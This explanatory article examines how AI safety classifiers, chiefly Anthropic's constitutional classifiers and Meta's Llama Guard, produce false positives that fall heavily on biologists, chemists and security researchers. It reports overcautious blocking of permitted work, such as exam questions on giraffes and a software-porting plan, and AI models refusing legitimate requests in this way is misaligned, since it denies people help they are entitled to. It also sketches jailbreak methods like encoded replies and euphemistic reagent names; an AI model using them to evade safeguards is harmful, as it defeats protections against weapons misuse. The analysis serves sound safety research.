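# How the false alarms of AI safety classifiers fall unevenly on different users and languages

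## How a shared safety classifier works and how its false alarms are counted

A safety classifier is a model, separate from an AI assistant, that scores the assistant's inputs and outputs for danger and can block them. AI companies use safety classifiers to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. A classifier misses some harmful text and flags some harmless text. A harmless request or answer that it flags is a false positive. One classifier usually screens all of a company's users, but some users get more false positives than others. People who write about cooking or tax law may never see one, while people who work with genes, pathogens or software vulnerabilities can get them repeatedly.

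In June 2026, a safety classifier blocked a programming request from Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates from sequencing data how much of each RNA transcript a sample contains. Patro wanted to rewrite salmon from C++ into another programming language, Rust, using Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes submitting a detailed porting plan with implementation and testing instructions. The system immediately flagged and rejected the request, then offered to send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Patro had already ported several of the lab's other programs to Rust fairly smoothly, mostly with Opus models.

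### From request to block or fallback

Anthropic published the basic design of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier checks the assistant's input and another checks its output. The input classifier is a language model. The system wraps the user's whole input in a template that describes the task, and the classifier predicts a verdict. If the verdict's score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer, the system blocks the request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that prompts flagged in this way never reached Fable 5. Patro's plan was rejected immediately, so it presumably failed at this stage.

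According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on recent Claude models screen memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's latest message, so a passage in an attached document can trigger a block.

A request that passes goes to the assistant, which writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that estimate crosses the threshold. Sharma and colleagues built it this way so that users could read an answer while the assistant was still writing it. The system cannot undo a stop, so a harmless answer gets through only if the estimate stays under the threshold at every token.

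Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. Some attackers disguise a dangerous question so well that only the answer gives it away, and the output classifier can catch that answer. Others ask the assistant to encode its reply so that it looks like gibberish, and Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block such requests. This training probably explains an odd class of false positives. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that Base64 strings, long system prompts and git commit hashes (hexadecimal labels that identify saved versions of code) can set off a filter meant for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

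When a classifier flags a request, the system either refuses it or uses a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off, and a notice shows which model answered. Developers who use the models through the programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. The second model has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. There is no fallback for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which a rival could use to train a competing model.

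Developers train assistants to decline dangerous requests, but people can get past that training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around an assistant's safeguards. A separate classifier helps block these attempts. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. A classifier is also easier to revise than the assistant itself. Anthropic rewrote and retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026 while Fable 5 stayed in service. As a result, the same assistant can accept a user's question one month and reject it the next.

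The classifier usually has no information about who is asking. The classifiers described by Sharma and colleagues compute a score from a sequence of tokens, so an identical conversation gets an identical score whether a physician, a student or a poisoner typed it. A user can add "I am a physician", but anyone can type that, whether or not it is true. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

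There are exceptions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from some classifier actions for vetted organisations, and the company now says it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards. A case from the launch of Fable 5 may be another exception. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, whose sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first turn almost every time, including one in which the only user input was "hello!". Famulare reported that no files or code were in the context. Something other than the typed message must have raised the score, perhaps stored text about his work, but the article does not establish a cause.

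### Constitutional classifiers and Llama Guard

Anthropic calls its safety classifiers "constitutional classifiers" because they are trained using a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model generates thousands of example requests and answers from the list, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. Sharma and colleagues found that including allowed content was essential to keep the classifier from flagging harmless requests. Anthropic first deployed the system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, only to guard against biological weapons. Its classifiers now also screen for cyberattacks, help with building competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a residual group of general harms. Anthropic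 runs all of them itself, on its own models.

Llama Guard comes from Meta, which first released it in December 2023. It is a guard model, a safety classifier built from a language model and offered for others to run. Anyone can download it and place it around any assistant, and Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, class it among the external guardrails, which assess inputs and outputs without changing the assistant. Its output is the word "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case a code for the kind of harm. The 8-billion-parameter model of version 3 covers fourteen categories:

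- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- hate, defamation, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons and the abuse of code interpreters
- privacy, intellectual property, elections, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice

Llama Guard's categories are much broader than Anthropic's, and most of them concern everyday speech rather than catastrophe. Whoever runs Llama Guard also decides what happens after an "unsafe" label, so two products that use the same guard model can treat the same message differently.

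### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that it has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. (The figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.)

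| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches nine of the ten harmful requests and is right about 99% of the harmless ones. Yet its precision is only 9 out of 109, or about 8%, which means that about eleven of every twelve requests it flags are harmless. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful requests it catches. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value, which would be very hard for any classifier, would still leave 10 false flags against 9 correct ones.

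Precision depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. On a test set with 1,000 harmful requests in 10,000, the same classifier flags 900 of the harmful requests and 90 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. A good precision score on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often a block in ordinary use is justified.

Papers on guard models often report a single figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful items caught). Islam and colleagues list an F1 of 76.8 for the larger Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, a standard set of test prompts. A guard would get that score if it caught 95% of harmful prompts and 64.5% of its flags were correct, or if those two percentages were swapped. The first guard would stop many more harmless users, but a developer can't tell from F1 alone which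 one they are getting.

Companies' own figures need similar care. Claburn quotes Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered "in less than five percent of sessions". That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, and it counts sessions rather than requests, which makes a large difference. If every request had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, 18% of sessions with twenty requests would contain at least one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* reports "low volumes of false positives" in biology as of September 2026. Biologists send only a small part of Claude's traffic, so the volume could be low even if the classifier wrongly stopped a large share of their requests.

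### False positives, over-refusals and intended blocks

When a user complains that "Claude refused", one of three things may have happened. The classifier may have flagged something harmless by mistake. The assistant itself may have declined a harmless request, which is called over-refusal, and adjusting the classifier won't fix that. Or the developer may have meant to block the request because the topic is dual use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm.

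Intended blocks are common in biology. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. After the August 2026 update, Fable 5 still passed queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

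Anthropic also keeps a safety margin around the dual-use zone, a band of very probably harmless requests that it blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It counts blocks in the margin as false positives, even though they are deliberate. It does not count dual-use blocks, because it defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. So when the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question about how to grow a virus, Anthropic counts the block as correct. Anyone who wants to know which users are affected has to add those blocks back in.

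Outside testers can distinguish over-refusals from classifier blocks fairly well. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier blocks a response, the API sets the stop reason field to "refusal", whereas the assistant's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Another field usually names the category, such as "bio" or "cyber". The API reports a blocked response as a success, so a tester who looks only for errors will miss it.

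Results from the first weeks of Fable 5 are harder to interpret. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers in June that both kinds of refusal returned the same stop reason and that only the category distinguished them. The category can be empty even for a classifier block. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log entry, so evaluators who did not search the logs could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic also degraded some answers about AI development without any notice, which no stop reason would have revealed. Within days, it promised to make this practice visible.

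The other method is to put the same questions to a control model. seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, fifteen from each of eight subjects, and sent them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with identical instructions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5 blocked 43 (36%), and the blocks were anything but evenly spread:

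| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The control rules out the wording of the prompts as the cause, and the error message cited Anthropic's usage policy, which suggests that the classifier blocked the questions rather than the assistant declining them on its own judgement. The samples are small, though. The study emphasises that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The 36% also depends on the mix of subjects, since a tester who had chosen only mathematics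 and philosophy would have reported zero.

Neither method shows whether a block was a mistake or intended. To determine that, a tester needs the developer's own account of what the classifier should catch. In June 2026 that account covered nearly all of biology, including giraffes. Bricken and colleagues described fallback "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity", which would also include Patro's genomics software.

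Later cases are less clear. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* asked six models a question from the molecular biologist Joshua Quick about how saponin, a plant compound that breaks open human cells, helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, and the other five, including Opus 5, answered. The refusal notice attributed the block to the model's safeguards, so this was not an over-refusal. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology and molecular design as examples of areas where Opus 5.5 falls back. Quick's question does not clearly belong to any of them, so only Anthropic could say whether it meant to block the question.

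## Why one threshold gives different groups different error rates

A classifier can apply the same threshold to everyone and still block some people far more often than others. A virologist's harmless questions share much of their vocabulary with requests for help with a weapon, while most questions about cooking share almost none. The virologist's questions therefore tend to get higher scores, and more of them exceed the threshold.

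### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores every request and its users fall into two groups, A and B. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve in each group, with a mean of 0 for A and 1 for B, because B's ordinary work sounds more dangerous. Scores for harmful requests from either group average 4, and all three curves have a standard deviation of 1. Real scores won't follow such neat curves, but any curve that thins out quickly towards its end gives much the same pattern.

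The developer sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of group A's harmless requests. For group B's harmless requests, that threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags about 9% of them if their scores follow a normal curve.

| Threshold | A's harmless requests flagged | B's harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 9% | 37% | 99.6% |
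| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 95% |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 75% |

Raising the threshold to 3.33 lowers B's false alarm rate to 1%, but the classifier then misses 25% of harmful requests instead of 5%. The relative gap between the groups also widens. B's harmless requests were about nine times as likely as A's to trigger the classifier at the old threshold, and they are 23 times as likely at the new one.

The overall false positive rate shows little of this difference. If B sends 2% of the harmless requests, the classifier flags about 1.2% of all harmless requests at the 2.33 threshold, close to the target. But B gets 16% of the false positives. If errors are independent, 85% of B's twenty-request sessions would contain at least one false positive, compared with 18% of A's.

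A score of 2.33 is also weaker evidence of harm when it comes from B. Harmful requests get that score 3.7 times as often as A's harmless requests do, but only 0.6 times as often as B's. If the same small share of each group's requests is harmful, a request from A with that score is about six times as likely to be harmful as one from B. To block both groups' requests at the same probability of harm, the developer would have to raise B's threshold to 2.94. B's false-positive rate would then fall from 9% to 2.6%, and the classifier would catch 86% of B's harmful requests. So most of B's extra false positives come from treating the same score as the same risk, and the rest arise because B's harmless requests are harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

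A developer can make that correction only if the classifier can identify who belongs to B. The text usually shows this if the group is defined by a subject, such as virology, but if it is defined by a profession, the classifier can rely only on what users say about themselves.

A classifier that was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would help B without letting more harmful requests through. If the developer could train the classifier so that harmful requests averaged 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 3.33 would flag 1% of B and still catch 95% of the harmful requests. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 partly to achieve this. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests, and said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content.

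### The cost of a wrong block and the cost of a missed harm

Where to put the threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of a wrong block and *H* the cost of a missed harm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pH*. The developer should therefore block when

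(1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, the cut-off falls to about one in a million. With the 0.1% cut-off, the developer accepts about 1,000 wrong blocks for every harmful request stopped among requests right at the cut-off. A classifier could then be worth using even if eleven of every twelve requests it flags are harmless. For biological weapons, where one success might kill a very large number of people, the rule supports blocking a great many harmless questions.

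The rule does not always justify blocking large numbers of harmless requests, though, because *H* should include only the harm that the block prevents, which is small if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies this idea in its cybersecurity rules for Fable 5, which aim to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities only where other widely available models could not easily find them. The rule justifies blocking a whole field only if every question in it is above the cut-off. If one biology question in a million is dangerous, *H* must be at least about a million times *C*, which is conceivable for a question about enhancing a virus but not for one about natural selection in giraffes, which any school textbook answers.

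The cut-off *C*/(*C* + *H*) is also valid only for calibrated probability estimates, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. It does not work for scores that merely rank requests by how suspicious they are. With calibrated estimates, about 1% of the requests given a 1% probability of being harmful are in fact harmful. A developer without such estimates can instead use a method described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which is to try many thresholds on a set of labelled examples, add up the errors weighted by how serious they are, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. A group with only a handful of examples in the set barely affects that total, and therefore the choice of threshold, however badly the classifier treats it.

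Using a single value of *C* for all users causes a similar problem. Suppose a wrong block causes a loss of 1 unit for 95 out of 100 users, who rephrase and carry on, and 100 units for the other five, who lose a day's work. The average loss is about 6 units. If *H* is 10,000, a developer who uses this average will block any request with a probability of harm above 0.06%. The right cut-off is about 1% for the five users and 0.01% for the other 95. The developer will therefore block a request from one of the five that has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, but would allow it using that user's own value of *C*.

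In principle, the remedy is a separate threshold for each case, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* recommends when costs differ between cases. Some developers now approximate this with looser filters for vetted users. Without such adjustments, a threshold set for the average case probably harms specialists most. Their requests get high scores because they work on sensitive subjects, and they are also most likely to need a detailed answer from the best model.

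### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin amounts to a deliberately low threshold. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look "very clearly safe" to get past the classifier. The company can adjust the margin, and for Claude Fable 5 it made the margin "much larger than in any prior launch". In the worked example, this would be like lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33. The miss rate falls from 5% to 0.4%, but A's false-positive rate rises by 8 percentage points and B's by 28.

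The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally block. If the margin is wide, the requests that slip through are mostly harmless, and the attacker still can't reach the dangerous material. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. The simple cost rule omits this benefit because it treats each request separately and doesn't account for attackers probing for gaps.

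Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, with a wide margin, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly" rather than wait for a more precise classifier. There is a decent case for this choice, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's best generally available model. A biologist whose questions were all rerouted to it in June was getting roughly the same answers as in May, while programmers, lawyers and accountants got better ones.

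The objection is that a few fields bore the burden of everyone else's early access. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and Anthropic did not narrow the biology classifier until August 7. Biology students and clinicians therefore waited about two months for a model that other people already had, and professional biologists waited longer. Security researchers had similar complaints. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a TechCrunch report, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post.

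Benchmark results show the same concentration. The launch figure was under 5% of sessions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards in place. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Someone who saw only the combined score of 22.0% would think the safeguards had little effect.

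It is also unclear whether a developer weighing its own losses will choose the threshold that is best for society. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the miss probably did little real harm, but Anthropic went nearly three weeks without its main product. The model returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, by Anthropic's account, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

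Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make a similar point in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, where they note that a bank's most profitable lending threshold may not be the best one for the public. An AI company's interests could push its threshold too far in either direction. The company has reason to block too much when a jailbreak would be embarrassing but harmless, since that hurts the company more than society, and too little when the risk is a pandemic, which would harm society far more than the company.

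Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the later model. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, not from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Users may now use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

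Two mathematical results limit how far a developer can equalize error rates across groups. Both came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

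Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examined three conditions that a fair score might meet. Translated to a safety classifier, they are:

- calibration within groups: of the requests from each group that receive a score of 10%, say, 10% are harmful
- balance for the negative class: harmless requests have the same average score in both groups
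- balance for the positive class: harmful requests have the same average score in both groups

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its requests that are harmful.

If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate *b*, the share of its requests that are harmful. So *b* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, where *x* is the average score of the group's harmless requests and *y* is the average score of its harmful ones. This rearranges to *b*/(1 − *b*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). Two groups with the same *x* and the same *y* must therefore have the same *b*, unless the classifier is perfect. In that case *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the right side becomes 0/0 and does not constrain *b*.

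Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions, using precision (the share of flags that are correct) instead of calibration:

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally precise ratings had to give the two groups different false-positive rates, different miss rates, or both.

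Harmful requests to an AI assistant are much rarer than reoffending. When the base rate *b* is tiny, *b*/(1 − *b*) is almost exactly *b*, so if precision and miss rates are equal across groups, the false-positive rates must differ by almost the same factor as the base rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 100,000 is harmful in group A and one in 10,000 in group B. The classifier would then have to flag B's harmless requests about ten times as often as A's. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the same point in general terms and warns that a gap this large may make equal precision an unsuitable goal in some applications.

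Kleinberg and colleagues' result constrains classifiers much less at such low base rates. The approximate version they proved compares base rates by subtraction, and one in 10,000 minus one in 100,000 is only 0.009 percentage points. By that measure the two groups' base rates are practically equal, so a classifier can come very close to meeting all three conditions. This does not help B's users much. The average calibrated score of a harmless request will be near zero in both groups, but B can still have ten times A's false-positive rate if the developer blocks every request that scores above 0.1%.

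Neither result shows that the gaps in today's classifiers are unavoidable. Groups can have very different false-positive rates even when their base rates are identical, as A and B did in the worked example. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, give another example, an invented fraud detector for insurance claims. A third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent, yet the detector flags 21% of the men's honest claims and 43% of the women's. A developer who wants to attribute a gap to base rates needs evidence of how much the base rates differ. That evidence is hard to get. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find ten. They would also have to judge for themselves what counts as harmful, because they can rarely observe what a user went on to do.

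Equal false-positive rates may not be the right goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should treat people with similar risks similarly, and that error rates will then differ because the distribution of risk differs between groups. In their analysis of the COMPAS data, a court that detained anyone with a 25% risk of violent crime would have to change that threshold to 17% for one race and 31% for the other to equalise false-positive rates. To do the same, a safety classifier would have to block cooking questions that are almost certainly safe, or answer virology questions that are riskier than those it blocks on other topics.

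This argument is sound, but it assumes accurate estimates of risk and similar costs for everyone, and neither assumption holds for safety classifiers. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could turn down creditworthy people by estimating risk from their postcode alone. The estimates would be calibrated, since they would be right on average for each postcode, but the bank would be ignoring what it could easily learn about each applicant. A classifier that assigns the same risk to every biology question makes much the same mistake, even if nobody intends it to. Its scores could be correct for biology questions on average and still be far too high for questions about giraffes.

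Base rates can also change in response to the classifier. If a developer raises the threshold for anyone who writes like a virologist, attackers have a reason to write like virologists, and the group's base rate goes up.

False-positive rates are fairly easy to measure. In a group where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the share of all requests that the classifier flags is within 0.01 percentage points of the false-positive rate. An outside tester can therefore estimate that rate from a sample of the group's ordinary requests, without knowing the base rate. Measuring miss rates and calibration requires many real harmful requests from each group, which outside testers don't have.

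## Constitutional classifiers on ordinary traffic and on chemistry questions

Anthropic has published refusal rates for its constitutional classifiers on ordinary traffic much more often than false-positive rates on specialist questions. In January 2025, classifiers built to guard against chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on a sample of Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The same classifiers flagged about 26% of the harmless chemistry questions in a graduate-level test. The way Anthropic trains its classifiers may explain part of that gap.

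### Training on invented examples

The forbidden part of Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons constitution covers acquiring, making, formulating and weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. It also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The allowed part is longer and names dozens of harmless chemistry topics, such as baking, batteries and soap, along with harmless topics from other fields, such as gardening. It also includes phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons.

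A language model trained only to be helpful, never to refuse, wrote the harmful and harmless examples, and another model removed any refusals. To get more variety, the team reworded the examples, translated them into other languages, changed the surrounding instructions and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. They also added ordinary harmless requests and answers collected from contractors rather than users. They then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs. Neither this paper nor its 2026 successor gives a refusal rate by language.

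When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on the allowed topics, the classifiers became much worse at stopping attacks, probably because of how the team set the thresholds. A classifier that has seen few harmless examples gives ordinary questions higher scores, so the developer must raise the threshold to let them through, and more attacks get through as well.

To set the thresholds for the two classifiers, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could flag at most 5% of single-message conversations and raise the refusal rate on longer ones by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 points. None of the limits concerned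 a specialist field, so the classifiers could have flagged every graduate-level chemistry question without exceeding any of them.

### Refusal rates in the 2025 paper

The team's first prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks, but it was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Better training and new thresholds greatly reduced the refusal rate. The table gives the results for the improved chemical-weapons classifiers.

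| Test set | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The 0.38% figure for Claude.ai comes from only about 19 extra refusals, so its margin of error is roughly 0.17 points either way. The classifier also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with a constitution that added biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. Anthropic later summarised the 0.38% as an increase in refusals "on harmless queries", although the sample was drawn from all conversations. This makes little practical difference because requests for chemical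 weapons are so rare.

The WildChat figure is the closest of the four to what an ordinary person with a chemistry question would experience. Claude itself refused 3.6% of these conversations, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. A few of those blocks may have been correct, since the filter selected conversations about chemistry without checking them for harm. But WildChat data had also been used to help set the thresholds, which would tend to make the block rate lower than it would be on fresh data.

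MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. MMLU has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, and its chemistry questions are at high-school and college level. GPQA is much smaller and harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", so that clever people outside the field would usually get them wrong even with a search engine. Many of its chemistry questions require predicting the product of a series of organic reactions.

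Sharma and colleagues counted every flag on these questions as a false positive, which is reasonable because they are exam questions and answering them doesn't involve building a weapon. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifiers screened only the questions or Claude's answers as well. GPQA has fewer than 600 questions across all three sciences, so the 26.05% could easily be off by several points, but sampling error can't explain a rate 17 times the one for MMLU.

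### Too little chemistry knowledge, or too few examples?

Sharma and colleagues think the GPQA result mostly reflects a lack of capability. A classifier has to understand an unfamiliar synthesis to recognize that a question about it is harmless, and a small model may not understand it. As evidence, they compared classifiers of different sizes at equal robustness, and the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions on both tests. If they are right, the problem should shrink as models improve.

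The evidence only partly supports that view. The team compared the classifiers at a robustness of 20%, apparently meaning that each caught a fifth of the attacks, whereas the finished system stopped more than 95%. A larger classifier might help less at the much stricter threshold a real deployment needs. Developers are also reluctant to use large classifiers because they have to run them on all their traffic, and even the small ones added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

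The training examples suggest another explanation. Most of the chemistry on the allowed list is household or school chemistry. A few entries are more advanced, such as nanomaterials and chromatography, but none mentions the multi-step organic synthesis common in GPQA, and "chemical synthesis" is on the forbidden list. A classifier trained on these examples could easily learn to treat advanced synthesis as a sign of harm. The team also left out examples from automated attacks, because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisy. This was a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it may have left the classifier with fewer examples of the borderline questions that working chemists ask.

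An experiment in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how much training examples can affect a classifier's errors. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its classifiers, split them by date, and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half. The success rate of attacks from the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false-positive rate on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would reverse much of this increase.

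Both explanations are probably partly true, but they have different remedies. If the classifier lacks capability, chemists have to wait for a better model or for a developer willing to pay for a larger one. If it lacks examples, the developer can add graduate-level chemistry to the allowed list and retrain. Anthropic did something like this for biology in August 2026, when it rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail.

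Anthropic's stated aims also leave little doubt that blocks on exam questions were mistakes in 2025. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says the filters "are not intended to block general scientific discussion". It also advises developers whose applications don't need biology or chemistry to rephrase requests to avoid those subjects. That advice is practical for a recipe app but not for a chemistry tutor, which has to discuss chemistry.

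### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Attackers had found ways past the older design, in which the output classifier saw only the answer. For example, they got Claude to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the question. The new system therefore uses "exchange" classifiers, which read the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

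Running a good exchange classifier on everything would have cost about 50% more than the old pair, so the team split the work into two stages:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude computes internally while it reads and writes, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

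A high score from the probe does not block anything by itself, so the team could let the probe be oversensitive. They also trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, because otherwise a single alarming word could stop a harmless answer.

The team tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment where the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a larger classifier, which cleared about 99% of it. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

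Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that nearly eightfold difference overstates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone, with a different model and different traffic, and it counted conversations rather than queries. Two intermediate versions of the new system refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute. The new system's main advantages over the old one are that it needs less compute and is harder to break.

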